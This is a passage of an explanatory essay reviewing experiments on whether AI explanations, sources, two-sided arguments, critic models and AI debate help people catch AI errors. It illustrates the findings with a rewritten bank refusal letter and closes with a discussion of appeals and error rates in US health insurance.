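An explanation in words may be more useful when the problem is also in words. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested university students on visual puzzles and LSAT questions. Each visual puzzle was a grid of shapes with one missing, and students had to work out which shape completed the pattern.

In a first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after reading the explanation.

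In a second experiment, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Cohen and colleagues measured *recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. Recovery is harder than rejecting a wrong answer, because the student also has to solve the puzzle. Students recovered from 16.2 per cent of errors when they saw a language model's explanation and from 37.5 per cent when they saw the probability the AI assigned to each option.

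Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations in visual puzzles "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the model's errors, but they report in the discussion that the differences in recovery were not statistically significant. Each group had 20 students, with four wrong answers per student, so the two percentages come from 13 and 30 successes out of 80.

The LSAT experiment had 80 students and the same mix of six right answers and four wrong ones.

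| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones. They seem to have got better at telling the two apart, since a general tendency to accept answers would not have led them to correct more wrong ones. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with the question and find the mistake. To do this with a visual puzzle, the student has to turn the explanation's sentences back into shapes.

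Students still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. The paper also prints the same test statistic for recovery and overall accuracy. One of the two is probably a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery is significant. Bansal and colleagues had also used LSAT questions, with far more people, and found no significant benefit from explanations, so the type of task can't fully explain the different results. The language model in the newer experiment may have written better explanations, or students may read more carefully than online workers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their two tasks also differed in the models, the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

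### Busy readers and unread explanations

People in these experiments had little to do except study the problem in front of them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a test of explanations during a real competition at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In the test, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw its written rationale.

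Evaluators who saw a rationale followed GPT-4's recommendation 12 points more often on criteria that called for personal judgement, but the rationale had no significant effect on factual criteria. This fits the idea that people rely on an explanation's persuasiveness when they have nothing to check it against. Evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it rejected a proposal on factual grounds, but they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

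Experts and non-experts reacted to the rationales in much the same way, unlike the doctors and lay people in the skin study. Expertise may protect people from being misled only when it includes a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A doctor can check in a dermatology textbook whether a feature suggests melanoma, but someone judging whether a proposal is innovative enough has no such reference.

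Following the advice more often did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 3,002 decisions, found that both groups with AI help made better decisions than people working alone, but that the rationales brought no further improvement. The rationales may also have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the consultancy Okoone, describes a further analysis that used four experts' decisions as the standard. It reports that the rationales substantially increased the number of good proposals that evaluators rejected.

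Screening is tiring, and a tired evaluator may welcome a ready-made argument for saying no. But the experiment did not vary people's workload, so it can't show that workload caused the effect. Still, the experiment resembles the loan officer's job more closely than the puzzles do. The officer has a queue of files and may never learn which refusals were wrong.

Many readers hardly look at explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident while comparing explanation designs. They asked people to predict from grades, debts and family background whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. To check attention, the researchers hid in one explanation an instruction to pick the wrong option. Of the people who saw that explanation,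 87 per cent did not follow the instruction.

The hidden instruction was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with the choice every participant had already made, so people had little reason to read on. A few may also have noticed the instruction and ignored it. But the timings also suggest that people often read little of the AI's output. The 283 people whose data were analysed, including some who saw no explanation, spent less than five seconds on the output in 44.8 per cent of cases. They took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

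This is a sensible way to save effort, but a reader who makes the same mistake as the AI is unlikely to study the explanation that might reveal it.

People read more when the AI disagreed with them, but reading more did not always help. They spent the longest on text explanations, which were very persuasive to people with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right. These participants switched to the AI's answer 76.7 per cent of the time when their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3 per cent of the time when the reverse was true. People with experience of AI did somewhat better, switching 51.1 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the subgroups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

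### Spotting the faulty step

Most of these experiments asked people to judge an answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) instead asked fifty people, recruited in university classes, to find the mistake in the reasoning. They had GPT-5 present its solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and planted one error in some of the solutions.

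| How the model set out its reasoning | People who preferred it overall | Sound solutions wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, with little reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Simple series of steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by a solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
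| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating errors and produced many false alarms. People did best with a simple series of steps. The extra structure in a plan or template may give readers more text to check without making the faulty step easier to see. The result adds to the evidence from Palod and colleagues that people's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them.

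But the experiment was small. False alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent are consistent with 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24 responses, so a few different answers could have changed the order. The gaps in locating errors are larger and harder to attribute to chance. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats and could have found an error in one version by remembering a correct one, which Denise can't do because she gets only one letter.

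### Noticing a mistake and acting on it

A reader who notices a mistake may still do nothing about it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that 26 of its scores were planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's real score on a five-point scale.

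The experts disagreed with the planted scores 44 per cent of the time and with correct AI scores 10 per cent of the time. The formulas used for the science students in the experiment by Palod and colleagues give the experts a sensitivity of about 1.1, roughly twice the highest figure for any group of students. The experts' task was easier in one respect, because Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video. Experts caught 29 per cent of the errors that were two points out and 55 per cent of those that were four points out. They were somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise (51 per cent) than undeserved criticism (40 per cent).

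The experts changed their own scores in only 21 per cent of cases with a planted error, compared with 17 per cent of cases in which the AI was right. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it, but an expert who has already scored a video fairly should keep that score when the AI gives a bad one. Missing a planted error also did limited damage, because the experts left most of their own scores unchanged.

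The damage would be greater in a workplace where the AI's output stands unless someone objects, because the 56 per cent of planted errors that experts let pass would become final. A referee in Nevada who reviews a drafted ruling works in roughly this way, as does a loan officer who approves a list of recommended refusals. In those jobs, noticing a mistake helps only if the person also changes the outcome.

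The experiment had no group that saw the AI's scores without its reasons, so it can't show whether the reasons helped anyone spot a planted error. The reasons could be useful when the AI was right. For example, the AI identified a mistake in a video about cell division, in which the narrator put DNA copying at the wrong stage. None of the 12 experts objected when they watched the video alone, and one said they didn't know enough to judge the point.

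### Advice about others and decisions about oneself

Across these experiments, explanations usually made people more willing to follow the AI when it was right. Their effect when it was wrong varied much more. Lay people judging moles accepted more wrong answers with a written explanation, radiologists accepted about as many with step-by-step reasoning as with almost none, and students answering logic questions corrected more. Most of the results fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only if the reader can use it to check the answer, as students could with the wording of a logic question. The clinicians who saw a biased model's highlighted images fit this view less well, since they had medical training and a visible clue. No experiment here varied only how much readers could check, so the view remains a hypothesis.

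Nearly all the participants were also in the loan officer's position, not Denise's. They received advice about someone or something else and could reject it. A decision subject like Denise has to persuade an organisation to change a decision that somebody has already made.

Some of the differences favour Denise. She knows her own circumstances and starts out disagreeing with the refusal, and Spillner and colleagues found that people spent longer on the AI's output when it contradicted them. But she has no training in lending, sees only one case, and may assume that a bank knows what it is doing. The lay people in the skin study come closest to her situation, because people use AI to check their own moles. However, the participants were looking at photographs of strangers, without knowing the patient's age or medical history, and had no reason to fear the answer.

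A bank therefore can't use the results from radiologists or students to estimate how many of its customers would notice a wrong refusal. To find out, researchers could ask people to apply for a mock loan using their real financial details, send them refusal letters that contain different kinds of planted mistakes, and count how many object to each kind.

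## Forms of explanation that expose more errors

When an AI system explains its output in writing, it usually gives one answer and argues for it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this "recommend and defend" and contrasts it with Tim Miller's proposal for *evaluative AI*, in which the system sets out evidence for and against several options without recommending one, and the person chooses. Researchers have tested this design and several others, and some of the designs raise the error detection rate more than the false alarm rate.

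### Arguments for and against several options

One of the largest gains comes from an experiment on reporting illegal posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report content they consider illegal and explain why. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, showed 450 people in Germany a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and asked them to choose the law that each illegal post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one law highlighted with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws with none highlighted. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

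When the AI was wrong, 74.0 per cent of people who read both sides chose the right law, compared with 46.0 per cent of those who saw a single recommendation. When the AI was right, 82.0 per cent of those who read both sides chose correctly, compared with 86.7 per cent of those who saw a single recommendation. That 4.7-point loss could be due to chance, but the true loss could also be more than five points.

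When the AI was wrong, the two-sided version gave the wrong law the better arguments and played down the other laws, but people still resisted the wrong law more often. They gained most when it was close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. But some of the other laws had only placeholder text, which may have helped people narrow down the options. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the results leave out one kind of false alarm. Reading both sides did not improve the reasons people wrote in their own reports.

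The two-sided version in the experiment added counterarguments and also removed the recommendation. Benk and Miller tested some of these changes separately in their word-theme experiment. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence to say that a theme was present as people working alone. When people had tools for exploring alternatives but also saw a recommendation, the amount of evidence they needed fell by 0.21, about as much as with a recommendation alone. Removing the recommendation may therefore matter as much as adding the other side. But none of the designs made people detectably better at the task. Decisions also took longer without a recommendation, averaging 48.5 seconds rather than 28.9.

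Simply naming an alternative answer helps less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

An older experiment found that showing both sides caused a larger loss of accuracy when the AI was right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims about facts in Wikipedia were true. Some read ChatGPT's explanation of its verdict, while others read one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. Reading both sides raised accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent when the verdict was right. Each group had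 only 16 people, although each person judged 20 claims.

Accuracy fell because ChatGPT could also argue well for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly put him fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. A reader with only the two arguments could not tell which was right. People who read only the relevant Wikipedia passages scored 79 per cent when ChatGPT was right and 54 per cent when it was wrong, about as well as those who read both arguments.

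### Sources and visible contradictions

Readers may therefore need evidence more than another argument. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Fact-checkers relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

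Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight hard yes-or-no and either-or questions, with answers from an imaginary AI system that was wrong half the time. The table shows their results, converted into rejection rates.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
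|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links to sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

People given only links rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the gain on wrong answers. People caught few of the wrong answers in any condition because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

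The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had links but opened none. Some may have opened a source because they already doubted the answer. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for links to irrelevant or invented pages.

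Explanations that contradicted themselves did help people catch mistakes. In one, the AI answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the mistakes on those three questions may also have been easier to catch for other reasons.

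Most people still accepted the self-contradictory answers, so Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. An explanation can contradict itself only if it is specific enough, and a developer who edits explanations to read more smoothly could remove the contradiction but leave the wrong answer.

### Thinking before reading

People can also form their own view before they see the AI's. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look more closely. Researchers call prompts that make people form their own view first *cognitive forcing functions*.

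Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. People looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice and was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to do one of three things before seeing the suggestion, which were to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

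When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the prompts cut the share of people who followed it from 64 to 48 per cent and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so the prompts recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all meals, accuracy was 57 per cent with the prompts and 56 per cent without them. By a rough calculation, the prompts lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right.

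In the skin disease study, physicians also deferred to the AI more when they saw its diagnosis before making their own. But prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of prompt failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

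The content of the prompt may matter as much as the pause. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing before judging its draft. Asking them to find the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although people considered it more helpful. Asking both questions did not help further. When people look for assumptions, they attend to what the text leaves out, which readers otherwise tend to miss.

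### A second AI that objects

A developer can use another AI model to look for flaws in a model's output. In the simplest version, the second model is a *critic* that lists specific faults, and a person checks whether each one is real, which is usually easier than finding the faults themselves.

OpenAI trained critics of this kind to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported nonexistent ones. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

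In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question. In each round, both write an argument, and each can answer what the other wrote in earlier rounds. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Supporters hope that a false position is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges go wrong with a single adviser because it obscures the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can point out.

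In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. Judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after questioning one adviser and 60 per cent with no help. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. This check, which many real disputes lack, gave judges some facts they could rely on.

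Later experiments used questions on which people already had opinions, and found smaller gains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser barely changed it, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The adviser's average combines two large, opposing effects, which can be calculated from the detailed results. Correct advice raised accuracy from about 62 to 84 per cent, and wrong advice lowered it from about 61 to 37 per cent. Debate protected people from the effect of wrong advice, but they also lost much of the benefit of correct advice.

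The newest test with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. The 507 participants were split among five versions of the experiment. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

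The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but people in that group started below 50 per cent, so random guessing would also have raised their accuracy. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, a final score of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's separate votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. When weaker AI models judged the debates, some improved and others got worse, so an organisation can't assume that an AI judge would do as well as a person.

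### Denise's letter, rewritten

Denise's bank could use several of these ideas in one letter. The original mentioned only her existing commitments, her payment history and "concerns about affordability". A version designed to expose mistakes might read:

> We have refused your application for £9,000. You scored 570 points, and we lend at 600 or above. Everyone starts with 500. We used only these four facts about you:
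>
> - Your income averaged £2,000 a month over the past twelve months, according to your current account. This added 200 points.
> - You repay £550 a month on other debts, according to the enclosed page of your credit file. This took off 110 points.
> - You have been in your job for 20 months, according to your application form. This added 20 points.
> - You missed a payment to Pellam Catalogue on 4 March, according to the same page of your credit file. This took off 40 points.
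>
> The best argument for lending to you is that your pay has gone up. Over the past six months it averaged £2,400, and on that figure you would have scored 610. The best argument against is that we can't be sure your pay will stay at that level.
>
> We did not consider when your existing debts will end or why you missed a payment.

The letter makes three kinds of mistake easier to spot. If the missed payment belongs to the other D. Hart, Denise can see at once from the catalogue company's name and the date that something is wrong.

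If the payment was hers, she can still dispute the bank's rule of averaging a year's pay, which the original letter did not mention. The new letter gives both income figures and shows that the outcome depends on which one the bank uses. She can argue that six months of higher pay is enough, and the bank then has to defend its rule.

Finally, suppose that £150 of her monthly repayments goes on a loan that ends next month. The bank's figure of £550 is correct today. Nothing in the original letter would have prompted her to mention that the loan is ending, but the last paragraph of the new letter does. Once the loan ends, her repayments would fall to £400 and she would score exactly 600.

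The bank could prompt Denise to think before it shows her its figures online by asking for her current pay and any payments she has missed. It could then highlight every difference between her answers and its records. A second AI model could draft the argument for lending, although a bank that prefers not to reopen cases might choose a weak model. Denise would still need an auditor to confirm the list of four facts or find an unfair pattern.

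The points may prevent some complaints that wouldn't change the decision. An applicant who scored 420 could see that removing a missed payment would raise her score only to 460. But the letter combines features that researchers tested on other tasks, so we can only guess how it would affect real borrowers.

### Time, dislike and false balance

These forms of explanation take longer to use. In the experiment on illegal posts, the typical decision with correct AI help took 236 seconds when people saw both sides and 204 when they saw a single recommendation. The extra half minute hardly matters to Denise, who has one letter to read, but it would add nearly two hours to a loan officer's work on 200 files. The debates about COVID-19 took about 11 minutes each, which is too long for a lender to spend on every application.

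People may also dislike the designs that help them most, so a company that chose its design by customer ratings could pick one that exposes fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues found that people considered the system more complex when it made them think first, and that those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, people rated its justification at 5.5 out of 7 with an explanation and 3.9 with links alone, but they caught nearly twice as many errors with the links.

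The most serious objection to showing both sides is false balance. If an AI system is nearly always right, giving its answer and the opposite answer equal space makes a well-supported conclusion look doubtful. The table shows estimates of when showing both sides is worth it. They assume that people would behave as they did in each experiment whatever the AI's error rate. In the last column, accepting a wrong output counts as ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

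| Experiment | Accuracy when the AI is right: one side, both sides | Accuracy when the AI is wrong: one side, both sides | Both sides better if the AI is wrong more than | Same, if missed errors are ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal posts | 86.7%, 82.0% | 46.0%, 74.0% | 14% of the time | 2% |
| COVID-19 claims | 84%, 70% | 37%, 70% | 30% | 4% |
| Wikipedia claims | 87%, 73% | 35%, 56% | 40% | 6% |

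A single recommendation would do better in every row if the system were wrong once in a hundred cases. These experiments also probably overstate how useful debate would be in practice, because the lone adviser was wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that in some of these comparisons, the AI has to defend whichever position the researchers assign.

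Letting the opposing side concede would reduce false balance. In the Wikipedia experiment, ChatGPT sometimes failed to make a case for the wrong side, and people explained about 27 per cent of their decisions by saying that both arguments had reached the same answer. Carro and colleagues required debaters to stick to their positions, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have agreed. That rule makes sense in an experiment, but a bank's customers would benefit from knowing that the other side had no case.

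Sekwenz and colleagues suggest saving two-sided explanations for cases in which the model's confidence is low or the user disagrees with it. This would suit disputes about Denise's income, where the result depends on which of two reasonable figures is used. It would not catch the other D. Hart's missed payment, because the system can be very confident in a refusal when nothing indicates that the record behind it is false. Every letter should therefore include the list of facts and their sources. The list contains no arguments for either side, so it creates no false balance, even if the system is rarely wrong.

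## From noticing a mistake to having it corrected

The rewritten letter shows Denise that the missed payment belongs to someone else, but she still doesn't have the loan. Somebody at the bank has to read her complaint, believe her, remove the payment and decide again. Contestability is the practical ability to get a decision reviewed and corrected in this way.

### Challenging a decision and working around it

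People easily confuse contestability with *recourse*, which in computer science means the ability to get a different decision from a model by changing facts about oneself. "With £300 more a month you would have been accepted" offers Denise recourse. She learns how to become a better applicant, on the assumption that the refusal was right. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, treat contestability as broader, including an explanation, a route for objecting and a process for reviewing the decision.

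European law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but does not specify how the company should review them. The law professor Margot Kaminski, whom Lyons and colleagues quote, doubts that a company will design a fair process when its interests differ from its users'. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, classifies appeal systems by whether the law sets detailed rules or general standards, and by whether it prescribes only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights. The European right is vague about substance as well as procedure, because it does not define which decisions a company must change.

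The legal scholar Marco Almada argues that an appeal after the decision comes too late to be the only safeguard. He proposes "contestability by design", in which people likely to be affected by a system help design it, and its interface later gives them information about a decision and a way to challenge it. If Denise's bank had shown its formula to a few hospital porters, one of them might have objected to the twelve-month average before the bank refused anyone.

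### What people need in order to object

Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about platforms' decisions to remove content. According to *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), 230 of them had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Those who appealed complained that they got no instructions, no reply or no contact with a human. Some of those who didn't appeal did not know how to, or did not expect an answer. Better explanations of the decisions would have solved few of these problems.

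Sometimes the main obstacle to correcting a mistake is the lack of an explanation. Houston's school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and dismissed some of them based on its scores. The company that designed the system kept its method secret. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that they could not meaningfully challenge a dismissal without more information.

*Designing for Contestation* uses Australian administrative law to list what else an appeal requires. People need notice of the decision and of how to challenge it, a reviewer who can look at the facts again, and a remedy if the reviewer agrees with them. The article also discusses whether a review by algorithm would return the same decision. It would in Denise's case, because the bank's formula will produce 570 every time until someone corrects the data. A person who reviews their own decision may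 also be reluctant to find fault with it. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reports that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it.

Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested explanations and appeal rights separately in a 2023 experiment with 267 people, who read about a loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect, which *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) calls a challenge to common assumptions about human involvement. The experiment measured how fair people thought the process was, so it can't show whether explanations or appeal rights get mistakes corrected.

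In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that researchers should study explanations together with the right to contest, and that explanations should cover both the outcome and why an organisation built and used the system. For Denise, that would include the bank's reason for averaging a year's pay, which she would need to know to argue against the rule.

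### Twelve corrections from 800 mistakes

The number of mistakes that appeals correct is:

corrected = wrong decisions × share noticed × share of those appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions and gets 800 wrong. Half of the people affected notice the mistake, which leaves 400. Of these, 5 per cent appeal, which leaves 20. If 60 per cent of the appeals succeed, the bank corrects 12 mistakes and leaves 788 uncorrected. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the stages at which mistakes can go uncorrected.

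| Change to the example | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Every appeal against a wrong decision succeeds | 20 |
| Everyone affected notices the mistake | 24 |
| A quarter of those who notice appeal | 60 |
| Everyone notices and a quarter appeal | 120 |

If better reasons only help people notice mistakes, they can at most double the number of corrections. But a precise reason could also give Denise the confidence to appeal and something definite to argue about. If everyone noticed, the share who appealed doubled to 10 per cent and 90 per cent of the appeals succeeded, the bank would correct 72 mistakes. That is six times as many as before, but still only 9 per cent of the total.

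The example also assumes that everyone affected by a mistake would want to correct it. Suppose that 400 of the 800 mistakes were loans that the bank should have refused. Those borrowers have no reason to complain, although some may regret the loan later. At the original percentages, 200 of the 400 people wrongly refused would notice the mistake, 10 would appeal and 6 would get the decision corrected. If the bank relied on appeals to find its mistakes, it would learn only of cases where it had been too strict.

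### American health insurance

US health insurers publish some of the most detailed figures on refusals and appeals. They use automated systems and, increasingly, AI to process requests, but the figures don't separate decisions by software from decisions by people.

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers refused about 85 million claims for treatment by doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or about 0.3 per cent. Insurers upheld roughly two-thirds of the appealed refusals, so appeals to the insurer reversed about one in 900 of all refusals. At least 5,881 people then took their case to an independent reviewer.

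The other refusals were not all mistakes that people ignored, since some claims were duplicates or arrived late, and a clinic can often correct a claim and resubmit it without appealing. But the stated reasons would not have helped patients much, because the most common categories in the insurers' reports were "other" (36 per cent) and administrative reasons (25 per cent). Many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey, only 40 per cent believed they could legally appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

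People appeal more often when an insurer refuses *prior authorisation*, the approval it requires before some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for people on Medicare, the public programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. In 2024, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and most appeals succeeded at least partly.

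| Type of refusal | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals that insurers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2025 | – | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care prior authorisation, 2025 | – | 47% |
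| HealthCare.gov prior authorisation, 2025 | – | 43% |

The nursing facility figures come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). HHS OIG is the watchdog for the US health department. The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers only the largest insurers and gives appeal results only for non-urgent requests. The fall from 80.7 to 67 per cent for Medicare Advantage may therefore reflect a different way of counting. (Medicaid is the public programme for people on low incomes.)

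Doctors' involvement probably explains part of the gap between 0.3 and 11.5 per cent. A doctor who has requested a treatment knows why the patient needs it, has the records and may have appealed to the same insurer before. The patient is also still waiting for the treatment, whereas a refused claim is for care that has already been given.

The design of the appeals process may matter too. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. KFF notes that HHS OIG has suggested this automatic review encourages insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal.

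### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

People tend to appeal the refusals they expect to overturn. So if insurers reverse 80.7 per cent of the refusals that people appeal, that does not show that about 80 per cent of all refusals are wrong.

In the bank example, the reversal rate can be very different from the error rate. Suppose the bank receives 25 appeals, 20 against wrong decisions and 5 against right ones, and reverses 12 of the wrong decisions and none of the right ones. Its reversal rate is 48 per cent, but its error rate is 8 per cent. Another bank could make 1,600 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, also receive 20 appeals against wrong decisions and 5 against right ones because its customers noticed a smaller share of the mistakes, and reverse 12 of the wrong decisions. It would have the same reversal rate but twice the error rate.

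Reviewers can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. In HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report, experts reviewed 250 refusals of prior authorisation from one week in June 2019. They estimated that 13 per cent of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of the refusals that people appealed.

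In 2019, people appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals and won just over 80 per cent of those appeals, so appeals reversed about 6 refusals in every 100. The sample suggests that about 13 refusals in every 100 were wrong. By this rough estimate, appeals corrected at most about half of the mistakes. The true share was probably lower, because a reversal does not always mean that the refusal was a mistake; the doctor may have supplied a document with the appeal that was missing from the original request. Even so, this system may have corrected a much larger share of mistakes than the 1.5 per cent in the bank example.

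Differences between insurers are equally hard to interpret. In 2024, people appealed only 1.6 per cent of Kaiser's refusals, and Kaiser reversed 51.0 per cent of those. Centene reversed 95.5 per cent of its appealed refusals. Centene may have made more bad refusals, received more incomplete requests, or given in more easily.

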